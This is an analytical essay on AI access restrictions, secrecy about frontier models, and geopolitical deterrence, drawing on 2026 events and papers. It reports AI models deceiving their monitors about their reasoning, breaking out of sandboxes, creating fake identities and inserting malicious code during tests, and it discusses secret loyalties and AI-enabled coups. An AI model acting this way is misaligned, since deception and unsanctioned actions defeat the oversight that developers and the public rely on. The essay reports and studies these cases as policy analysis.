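The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) suggests that countries denied access may turn to Chinese models instead. Those models would limit the harm of exclusion, though they would be poor substitutes for the few tasks where the best model is far ahead. The shift would also weaken the American case for restriction, because Washington would have lost influence over how those countries use AI.

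### Can a temporary lead become permanent?

Supporters of restriction can point out that the exclusion did not last. Fable 5 reached the public about nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but without some of the cyber abilities. In August Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By November, large business customers could use Mythos 5.2 through that product without passing the separate vetting for cyber work, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

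The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but worries about the precedent. Leicht's forecast shows how a series of temporary restrictions could create a lasting gap. If developers restrict every new model for a few months, the public will get each one around the time that approved users move on to the next, and so will always be a few months behind.

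How much this matters depends on what the leaders can do with a few months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a future in which AI does most research and the economy grows at an accelerating rate, and gives a simple example of how a small lead could then grow. If the size of an economy at time *t* is e^(t²), and one group is one unit of time ahead of another, the leader's economy is e^((t+1)²), which is e^(2t+1) times the size of the other's. That ratio is about 20 at *t* = 1 and about 150 at *t* = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the same head start would give a constant ratio of about 2.7.

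The leader could also use its early wealth to obstruct those behind it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might buy up scarce minerals and good sites for power stations, file patents on a huge scale, or influence regulations in its own favour. If machines replaced much human labour, owners of capital and land would receive most of the income, and other people would find it harder to catch up by working. They also consider the possibility that a small group might seize power outright. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI.

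The growth example assumes that both groups follow the same curve and that the one behind learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers copy the leader, hire away its staff and read published research, and open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. Model access alone is therefore less likely to give a lasting advantage. The argument is stronger for things followers cannot copy, such as land and minerals, and for a period of growth so fast that a few months would be enough to secure them.

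### From inequality to strife

Inequality does not always lead to conflict, because people may tolerate a gap they consider fair or expect to close. But Leicht writes that when countries shared unevenly in earlier industrial revolutions, the changes in wealth and power led to mass migration, revived old conflicts and destabilised democracies. Exclusion from AI could have similar effects if it cost people their jobs or left their public services visibly worse than those of a neighbouring country. The restrictions on Mythos have not had these effects. The known disputes of 2026 were among officials, banks and developers, and the restrictions were probably too brief and too specialised to affect most people's lives.

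There was, however, resentment between allies. European central bankers complained in public, finance ministers took up the matter, and after the US order in June, Anthropic's chief executive attended a working lunch with G7 leaders. The June expansion probably addressed some of the complaints, but the US order ten days later gave the same governments a new complaint.

There is good evidence that exclusion has caused alarm, but so far only slight evidence that it has set off crash programmes to catch up. Ng reports that the events of June accelerated efforts by companies and governments to find AI that nobody else could switch off. He compares this to semiconductors, where he says China made slow progress for decades and sped up after the United States limited its access. But calling for independence is much easier than paying for a frontier model. Clubic mentions a €125 million German programme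 to create Europe's first frontier laboratories. That is about the size of the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing alone, and the programme already existed when the ministers met.

If restricting access does lead others to start their own programmes, those programmes would undermine the restriction. Each new developer could publish the capability, fail to protect it from theft, or skip safety work to catch up.

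### When would a leader share its technology?

Sharing a technology does not necessarily calm a rivalry, because the recipient may use it to arm itself. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this problem as a game between two countries, a technology leader and a laggard. The paper is about technology in general, not AI.

The leader first decides whether to offer its technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept. Each country then divides its resources between arms and consumer goods. The technology is dual-use, so better technology helps a country produce more of both. With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes its own goods. Otherwise there is conflict, and the two countries divide all the goods in proportion to their arms. If country *i* has technology αᵢ and makes Gᵢ arms, it has Xᵢ = αᵢ − Gᵢ goods left,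 and its expected payoff is

Uᵢ = σXᵢ + (1 − σ) × [Gᵢ / (G₁ + G₂)] × (X₁ + X₂).

The laggard always gains from better technology, so it accepts any transfer that improves its own. A transfer can benefit the leader too, because a more productive laggard makes more goods and the leader may win a share of them in a conflict. But the laggard also makes more arms, and the leader responds by making more of its own. A very backward laggard spends everything on arms, so a small improvement in its technology produces only more arms and leaves the leader worse off.

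The table applies the paper's formulas to a leader with a technology level of 100. It assumes that conflict is certain (σ = 0) and that a transfer raises the laggard to the leader's level. Each cell gives the result without a transfer, then with one.

| Laggard's starting level | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff | Total arms | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.7 → 50 | 23.2 → 50 | 33 → 100 | Refuse |
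| 20 | 42.0 → 50 | 29.0 → 50 | 49 → 100 | Offer |

The leader's choice changes when the laggard's starting level is 12.5, one-eighth of the leader's own. If peace and conflict are equally likely, it changes at about 5, so the leader is more willing to share in a safer world. The leader is less willing to share if the laggard can absorb only part of the technology. If conflict is certain and the laggard can reach no more than a third of the leader's level, the leader never offers to share.

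The countries furthest behind are the least likely to get help, a result Camacho and colleagues call a low-technology trap. In the first row of the table, the transfer would raise the two countries' combined payoff, since the laggard would gain 26.8 and the leader would lose only 3.7. The laggard could compensate the leader and still come out ahead. But the game does not let them bargain over such a payment, and countries that expect to fight might not trust each other to honour a deal.

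Sharing makes both countries in this game arm more, so more of their resources go into weapons whether or not a conflict occurs. Sharing does not make peace more likely, because σ is set outside the model. A leader may gain from sharing, but nothing in the paper suggests that sharing technology will by itself prevent a war.

The paper compares these predictions with patents that inventors filed in foreign countries between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of potential conflict. Where there were sanctions, fewer patents went from leaders to laggards if the technological gap was large or the laggard had little capacity to absorb technology. This fits the theory, but patents are an imperfect measure of sharing because an inventor may file one abroad to stop local companies from using an idea.

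The game also assumes that the laggard cannot build the technology itself or get it from a third country, so refusing to share always keeps the technology from it. With AI, a refusal may push the laggard into a crash programme or towards a Chinese open model. The game treats a transfer as permanent, but an AI developer can withdraw hosted access if relations worsen. This makes hosted access safer for the leader to offer and less valuable to the laggard than a permanent transfer.

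### What open weights equalise

Publishing a model's weights makes users less dependent on foreign governments, because those governments cannot switch off a downloaded copy. The Stimson Center adds that many developing countries are adopting open models because they are often cheaper than closed ones and easier to adapt to local languages and needs.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, running Kimi K3 on the 64 chips that Mozilla lists for it would cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million for a year of continuous use. A large company can easily afford this, but a village clinic or a small university department cannot. Most users would instead pay a company that hosts the model for many customers, so they would again depend on a supplier. They would still be better off than with a closed model, because several suppliers can offer the same weights and compete on price.

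Open weights also do not equalise how much people can use a model. An organisation with 6,400 suitable chips could run a hundred copies of Kimi K3 at once, while one with 64 could run a single copy. If AI systems do research or write software, the number of copies may matter as much as the model's quality. People with little hardware can run smaller open models, but these are weaker.

Asawa and Gonzalez argue in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that few organisations have the data, staff and computing power to train a frontier model, and those that do have little commercial reason to give it away. If all the published models are weaker than the private ones, the leading companies keep their advantage. Nobody could enforce the safeguards on a published model as strong as the best private ones, and governments would be unlikely to allow its release.

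One proposal is to create public-interest institutions with enough money and computing power to work at the frontier. They could train researchers, advise governments and give trusted outsiders close access to models without publishing the weights. This would reduce AI companies' near-monopoly on expertise, which open weights alone would not do. However, the proposal leaves open how these institutions would be run, and someone would still have to decide which outsiders to trust.

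Openness therefore does more to reduce dependence than to reduce inequality of wealth. It helps most in countries that already have chips, engineers and cheap electricity but cannot rely on American permission.

### Sharing benefits without sharing weights

Benefit-sharing means giving outsiders part of what a capability produces without giving them the means to copy it. A developer or its government could offer money, medicines discovered with AI, help with cyber defence, or monitored use of a model on the owner's machines. This is meant to leave the balance of power roughly unchanged. Handing over the model's weights, or a veto over how the developer uses the model, would change that balance. The distinction is not sharp, because a large enough payment also makes the recipient more powerful.

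Anthropic has tried small versions of this in cybersecurity. It donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing, and in August it announced a $35 million fund to secure open-source software. Through Claude Security, customers can have Mythos check their code for flaws without getting unrestricted use of the model. These measures help with defence, but they give outsiders no share of the wider income that AI may bring.

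Giving a poorer country money may reduce conflict more than giving it technology. Camacho and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by two of them, in which the poorer country has more reason to start a war because it has more to win. A payment from the richer country narrows the gap between them and weakens that motive. A gift of dual-use technology also narrows the gap, but it makes both countries arm more. However, a government can spend money on weapons too.

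A promise to share the benefits of AI is hard to make believable. A country might agree to stop developing dangerous AI in exchange for a share, then find that the leader has become too powerful to hold to its word. Hosted access is especially easy to revoke, as the events of June 2026 showed. Generous terms could also encourage a country to start a risky programme just to be offered benefits for stopping it. Recipients may also use the help for other purposes. Atoms for Peace, a US programme to share civilian nuclear technology, may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

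Leicht suggests a bargain that relies less on trust. A country would offer an American company cheap electricity for a data centre on its territory in return for a contract guaranteeing access to the best models. If the company broke the contract, the country could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive, idle building. If the US government ordered the company to break it, the government would face complaints from its own technology industry. But a country needs spare electricity and an attractive site to make such an offer, and many of the countries furthest behind have neither.

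## What happens when outsiders do not know a capability exists?

European banks could complain about being denied Mythos Preview because Anthropic had publicly announced the model. If a developer keeps a capability fully secret, outsiders do not know there is anything to complain about. A bank will not hurry to secure its software against a tool it has never heard of. Independent scientists cannot check whether the developer understands its own model, and voters cannot object to how the developer uses it.

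### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) applies this concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance someone will train one before 2030.

In April 2025 he guessed that developers typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because publicity could bring a public backlash, spur on competitors or prompt a government to shut the project down. The secret would also be easier to keep than most, because fewer people need to know about it once a company has automated its research.

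During that delay, Kokotajlo argues, only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether the system was aligned, meaning that it had the goals and limits its developers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Some alignment failures are easy to notice and fix, but in others the system tries to hide the problem. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few failures of the second kind, and thinks that a single one could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than its overseers. He thinks the group would most likely end up with a misaligned system and believe it was aligned.

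If the system did turn out to be aligned, the same few people would have extraordinary power. Kokotajlo hopes they would give it up, but he can see why they might not. For example, they might fear prosecution for reckless decisions they had made, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

The first half of the argument assumes that a small team would miss faults that a larger group would catch. The second half assumes only that the system is very powerful and does what its owners want, so better alignment research would not address it.

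### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would intensify the race, and the winner would be whoever skimped on safety or used AI most aggressively to take power. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what a developer announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying even if the American public does not, much as Soviet agents learned of the atomic bomb project while it was kept secret from most of Congress. If so, secrecy mainly keeps information from people who might have helped.

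He also came to take the concentration of power more seriously. He once thought the best protection was for well-meaning people to build AGI first, but he now expects that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

His proposal is a compromise between secrecy and open weights. Once AI passed a set score on certain tests, companies would have to publish the best results of their internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also have to publish a safety case, a written argument for why the system does not endanger the public, and let their employees criticise it openly. The weights would stay private so that terrorists could not get them.

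Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for faults. If each researcher independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting a particular fault, a team of 30 would find it about 3% of the time, and a group of 1,000 about 63% of the time. Real researchers are less independent because they read the same papers and run similar tests, and a fault that the model actively hides might escape all of them. The company's leaders would still make the final decision.

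### How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger to democracy in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection.

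The paper describes three ways this could happen. A political or military leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Developers could build an AI system with a secret loyalty to themselves that remained after an army or government adopted it. Or a few people with exclusive access to AI far better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking could use it to build up their power until they could stage a coup.

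Secrecy most helps a group that seeks power through exclusive access to an AI system, but the group must still meet several conditions. Its AI must be good enough at the relevant tasks to replace large numbers of skilled people, and so far ahead that nobody else's AI can counter it. Its members must be able to use the system for this purpose without the model refusing or colleagues stopping them. They must then turn their advantage into control of armed force or of the institutions that command it. If outsiders do not know that the capability exists, they have less time to prevent any of this.

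There is no public evidence that any developer met these conditions in 2026. Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview lasted only about a month, and hacking skill alone does not give anyone control of a country. The argument is stronger in the scenario of accelerating growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider, where a lead of a few months could be decisive.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several independent parties, enforce rules against misuse by insiders, and have the systems audited for secret loyalties. Restricted access could therefore reduce the danger if the approved users could check one another. Merely announcing that a capability exists would do less and would not reveal a secret loyalty.

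A developer could instead inform only the government, but that may just move the power to different people. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argues that a fully informed US president would take control, by nationalising the project or by subtler means. The commenter doubts a public announcement would work much better, because the government could subvert any democratic process the developer set up, and no existing process reliably combines the wishes of all humanity.

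Kokotajlo anticipated part of this objection. He expects even power-hungry developers to tell the White House, because a president who already knows about the project will see a later whistleblower as a traitor. That is one reason he wants the public and outside scientists to know too. They could then notice earlier if someone tried to seize power, although they might still be unable to stop it.

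### What companies kept internal in 2026

The delay before the announcement of Mythos was shorter than Kokotajlo's guess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company first had models of this class in February. It announced Mythos Preview five to ten weeks later, on 7 April, though the March leak had already revealed the model's existence. A very small group had also been trying the model before the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

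In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that employees were using this "Model 2" heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data. Anthropic said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one to Mythos. The company was also less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

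After Anthropic disclosed Model 2, one AI analyst told Axios that the company would probably reach AGI first if it carried on internally while its competitors slowed down. Nobody outside Anthropic could have raised that objection if the company had kept quiet about the model.

A less orderly disclosure followed on 24 November, when Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some of these models reportedly gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others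 wanted the companies to stop training new models.

According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, the staff also discussed a middle course, in which the companies could offer the models' abilities through business, scientific and mathematical applications without giving the public full use of them. Outsiders had already seen some such results. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A published proof is good evidence that a model is strong at mathematics, but it reveals little about whether the model deceives its developers.

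Limiting a model to employees does little to prevent harm the model might cause on its own. Anthropic made this point in its reply to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports. The company had gone further in its August *Risk Report* (2026), claiming that certain known or situation-dependent forms of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use.

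An internal model can affect outsiders before any customer has used it, as the July intrusion into Hugging Face showed. Employees may give such a model access to valuable code, powerful computers and the training of its successors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AISI recorded when it tested Anthropic and OpenAI models on cyber tasks. Most of these actions involved Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

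### What outside reviewers found

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has had some of the closest outside views of AI companies' internal models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out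 misalignment".

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither.

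METR next investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Including unreleased models made it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which someone looking only at released models could argue.

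If this estimate is right and progress is now twice as fast, two months of secrecy conceal as much progress as four months did before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds by July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time.

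### Does disclosure mostly help competitors?

Outsiders could not fully check these findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially valuable.

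A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay worries that disclosure could help a company's American competitors. The Chinese government may learn what an American company is doing from spies, but American companies probably spy on each other less. Test results, model access and talkative employees could show competitors which research is worth copying and help them raise money for it. Another worry in the comments is that companies that spend more on safety may also be better at keeping secrets, so a disclosure rule could hurt them more than it hurts reckless companies.

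One answer in the same discussion is that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, while the public hears rumours but can dismiss them as hype until a credible source confirms them. The reaction to METR's report fits this explanation. According to thezvi, the laboratories had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up, but many people changed their forecasts only when METR published it.

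The news that AI has doubled the pace of research may encourage competitors, but a description of the methods would help them much more. McCandlish's argument therefore supports withholding the causes of the speed-up more strongly than it supports hiding the speed-up itself, and Anthropic did let METR publish its main conclusions. How much such conclusions spur competitors on is discussed later, with the models of racing.

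Public knowledge may also fail to restrain anyone. After Axios' November account, Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK. These statements put some political pressure on the companies but did not oblige them to act. Public pressure could even reduce spending on safety. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay put the chance of this at 2% to 20%, because companies might focus on public relations, legal threats and economic complaints instead.

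### What developers must report about internal models

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. Anthropic says its evaluators will have about as much access as an employee. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the scheme is voluntary and that the companies still largely control what the evaluators see and publish. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a laboratory should do this work.

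California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less than Kokotajlo proposed. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of those risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so officials may learn of a danger that the public never hears about.

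The law requires a public report on a particular model only when the developer makes it available to others. A company can therefore use a much stronger model internally for months without announcing that it exists. The duty to report assessments also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model would not fall under this duty just because it gave its owner a large commercial or political advantage.

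Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including incidents that involve internal models. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not meet either test.

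A company's compliance framework may commit it to very little. According to thezvi, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework, saying the company needs flexibility.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Most of its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then.

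Employees can sometimes fill these gaps. SB 53 protects staff responsible for safety if they report a serious danger to the authorities or certain colleagues, but not if they tell a journalist. The public learned of the debate over internal-only models from staff who told a journalist.

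## Does secrecy protect an AI project from sabotage or attack by rival states?

Foreign governments could also read what worried employees told Axios in November 2026. A rival state that learns of a powerful unreleased model can steal its weights, corrupt its training, or cut power to a data centre or bomb it.

Secrecy can protect an AI project from sabotage or attack because rival governments may not know that it exists or where it is. But a government that suspects there is a secret project without knowing its purpose may assume the worst and attack one it would have left alone had it known the project was harmless.

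Strategists now discuss such attacks in public. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on what the United States might do if China were set to build AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the former White House official Jacob Stokes suggested sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and described missile strikes as the last and most dangerous option. A commentary in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, likened talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. Neither the report nor the commentary is government policy, but officials on both sides have reason to plan for such attacks.

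### When is an attack worth its cost?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how secrecy can either prevent an attack or provoke one. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if another country used AI to gain a decisive advantage, and would lose 30 through retaliation and diplomatic damage if it attacked that country's project. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project is a bid for such an advantage, and *q* the chance that an attack would stop it. Attacking is worthwhile only if *p* × *q* × 100 is greater than 30.

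| The project | *p* | *q* | Expected loss avoided | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and unsuspected | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3 | No |
| Hidden but suspected | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | Yes |
| Hidden, suspected and hard to locate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 24 | No |
| Open and harmless | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| Open bid for dominance | 1 | 0.9 | 90 | Yes |

Secrecy protects an AI project from attack unless a rival is suspicious and knows roughly where the project is. Even if the rival correctly estimates a 0.6 probability that a hidden project is dangerous, four in ten such attacks would hit a harmless one. An open and harmless project is the safest, although the rival knows exactly where it is. An open bid for dominance is the most exposed, so a government that expects an attack has good reason not to make such a bid.

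*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) builds a theory of preventive war on this last point. Many scholars had argued that a large and rapid shift in power is enough to cause such a war. If one country's economy is growing quickly, its rival may prefer to fight now, because the growing country cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Debs and Monteiro reply that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can choose not to make. If the rival can see that choice perfectly, the threat of war deters the investment and peace prevails.

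War becomes possible when a government can hide its investments in a weapon. The government may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a secret program.

A government that builds nothing may still be attacked, as the same illustration shows. Suppose the rival has no useful evidence, and a successful secret bid is worth 100 to the builder and costs 70. If the rival expected no bid, it would not attack, which would make a secret bid worthwhile. But if it expected a bid, it would attack, and the builder would do better not to bid. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably. With *q* at 0.6, the builder makes a bid half the time and the rival attacks half the time, so half of all attacks hit a country that was not making a bid.

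If better weapons raise *q* to 0.9, the builder makes a bid only a third of the time and the rival attacks only a third of the time, but two-thirds of the attacks are now mistakes. More effective attacks therefore deter more bids and make each attack more likely to hit an innocent target. The US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an example of acting on a mistaken suspicion. Its main justification was Iraq's supposed stockpiles of banned weapons, but inspectors found none afterwards.

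AI fits this theory only in part. A government can decide whether to fund a military AI project, but companies also improve their models to sell them, and the same improvements may help a model both write software and plan attacks. A government could not easily stop this progress without shutting down an industry. To that extent, AI resembles economic growth more than a weapons programme, and openness alone might not keep the peace. Openness also deters a bid only if an attack would probably work. If *q* were 0.25, the rival would not attack even a project it was certain about.

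### What a government gains by revealing a secret capability

Despite the fear of attack, a government may want its rivals to know about a powerful capability so that they will be more careful. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) examines why this is difficult for capabilities that depend on secrecy. A new tank still works after the enemy hears of it, but a way of disabling enemy missiles through a software flaw may not, because the enemy can fix the flaw.

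In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans lost much of this ability and needed years to recover some of it. But a hidden capability cannot deter anyone. *Conceal or Reveal?* says in its abstract that an adversary unaware of the real balance of power will be "unimpressed" by it.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, conclude that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they have another way to do the same job and when it is doubtful that the adversary could respond. With an alternative available, the state loses less if the adversary blocks one of them. The political benefit of revealing the capability lasts longer if the adversary is slow to respond or lacks the means to do so.

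Their earlier essay gives one example of concealing a capability and one of revealing it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses quite easily, so the Americans had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration exposed a Soviet lie by revealing that it had listened to Soviet air-defence radio. It gave up little by doing so, because the ability was hardly unique and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures.

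A government can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could show that it can hit ships from a certain distance without disclosing the missile's technical details. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, but apparently fed them false information about the technology. A 1988 assessment by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth. However, an adversary who is shown so little may not believe the claim.

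This approach suits AI in some ways. A single undisclosed software flaw is like the submarine tracking, because it loses its value once the other side fixes it. A model that can find new flaws is much easier to reveal, since its owner can use it to look for another flaw when someone fixes the first. Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do but kept the weights private, and the model still worked. Rivals could respond by securing their software, which was partly the purpose of the announcement.

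The comparison is weaker for a capability still in development. American submarine tracking already worked when the Soviets learned about it, so they could only try to counter it. A rival that hears about an unfinished AI system can still try to stop the project or build its own. Announcing a system a year before it is finished may therefore invite an attack, even if revealing the finished system might deter one.

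Secrecy can also make it harder for a government to manage its rivals' fears. Green and Long note that very few American officials have a full picture of the country's secret programmes. A diplomat who does not know about a project cannot reassure a foreign government about it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals could keep one another in check by making AI projects visible and easy to sabotage. A country that controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate all others, and a country that lost control of it might destroy them. Either danger would give rivals reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

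The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a country would not bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project first.

Rival states could escalate their attacks in stages. They would start by spying on a developer's messages and staff. Saboteurs could then covertly steal weights, degrade training or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies would come next, followed by physical attacks. In the final stage, a country might attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

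The paper also argues that a developer could not easily avoid sabotage or attack by hiding. A huge data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Even rumours of such a project might alarm rivals. The paper therefore recommends formal understandings not to fortify data centres, comparing these understandings to the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles.

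The proposal depends on rivals knowing enough to leave harmless projects alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, place large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its code. In the earlier illustration, these measures would keep *q* high for a real bid and bring *p* close to zero for an ordinary data centre.

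Fear of a shared catastrophe might not be enough to stop a race without such threats. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. If a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π, brings a gain *V*, causes a disaster *D* if it fails and costs *I* to launch, the attacker breaks even when

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

For example, if π is 0.5, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 to justify a strike. If *D* doubles, the prize must exceed 2,020. In the AGI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe in this model, so the size of *D* does not affect a country's decision to go ahead. *D* would matter if countries could sabotage their rivals, because a country that waited could also act to prevent the disaster.

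### Can a rival see a bid for dominance coming?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could judge one another's progress well enough. A government might see a rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service and sabotage what it mistakes for a superintelligence project. It might also miss a new algorithm and respond too late. Chips and data centres are easier to observe than new algorithms, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

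Arnold also expects secrecy to be self-reinforcing. A country that fears sabotage will want to hide its progress and might spread false information to make that progress look slower. Its rival, knowing this, will trust reassuring evidence less. Each may then want to attack first because it believes the other wants to. The spying needed to check on a project can also make matters worse, since a spy who can measure its progress may be able to steal its methods.

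In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that governments could agree on where to draw a red line. He argues that a good one must be impossible to cross unnoticed and far enough from the danger to leave time to respond. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a country could advance in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will do, and they often improve a model after its main training is over.

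He also finds the demand for inspections circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but it may need inspections to find out which projects are dangerous. It could threaten other targets instead, although that would look like blackmail and carry a greater risk of war.

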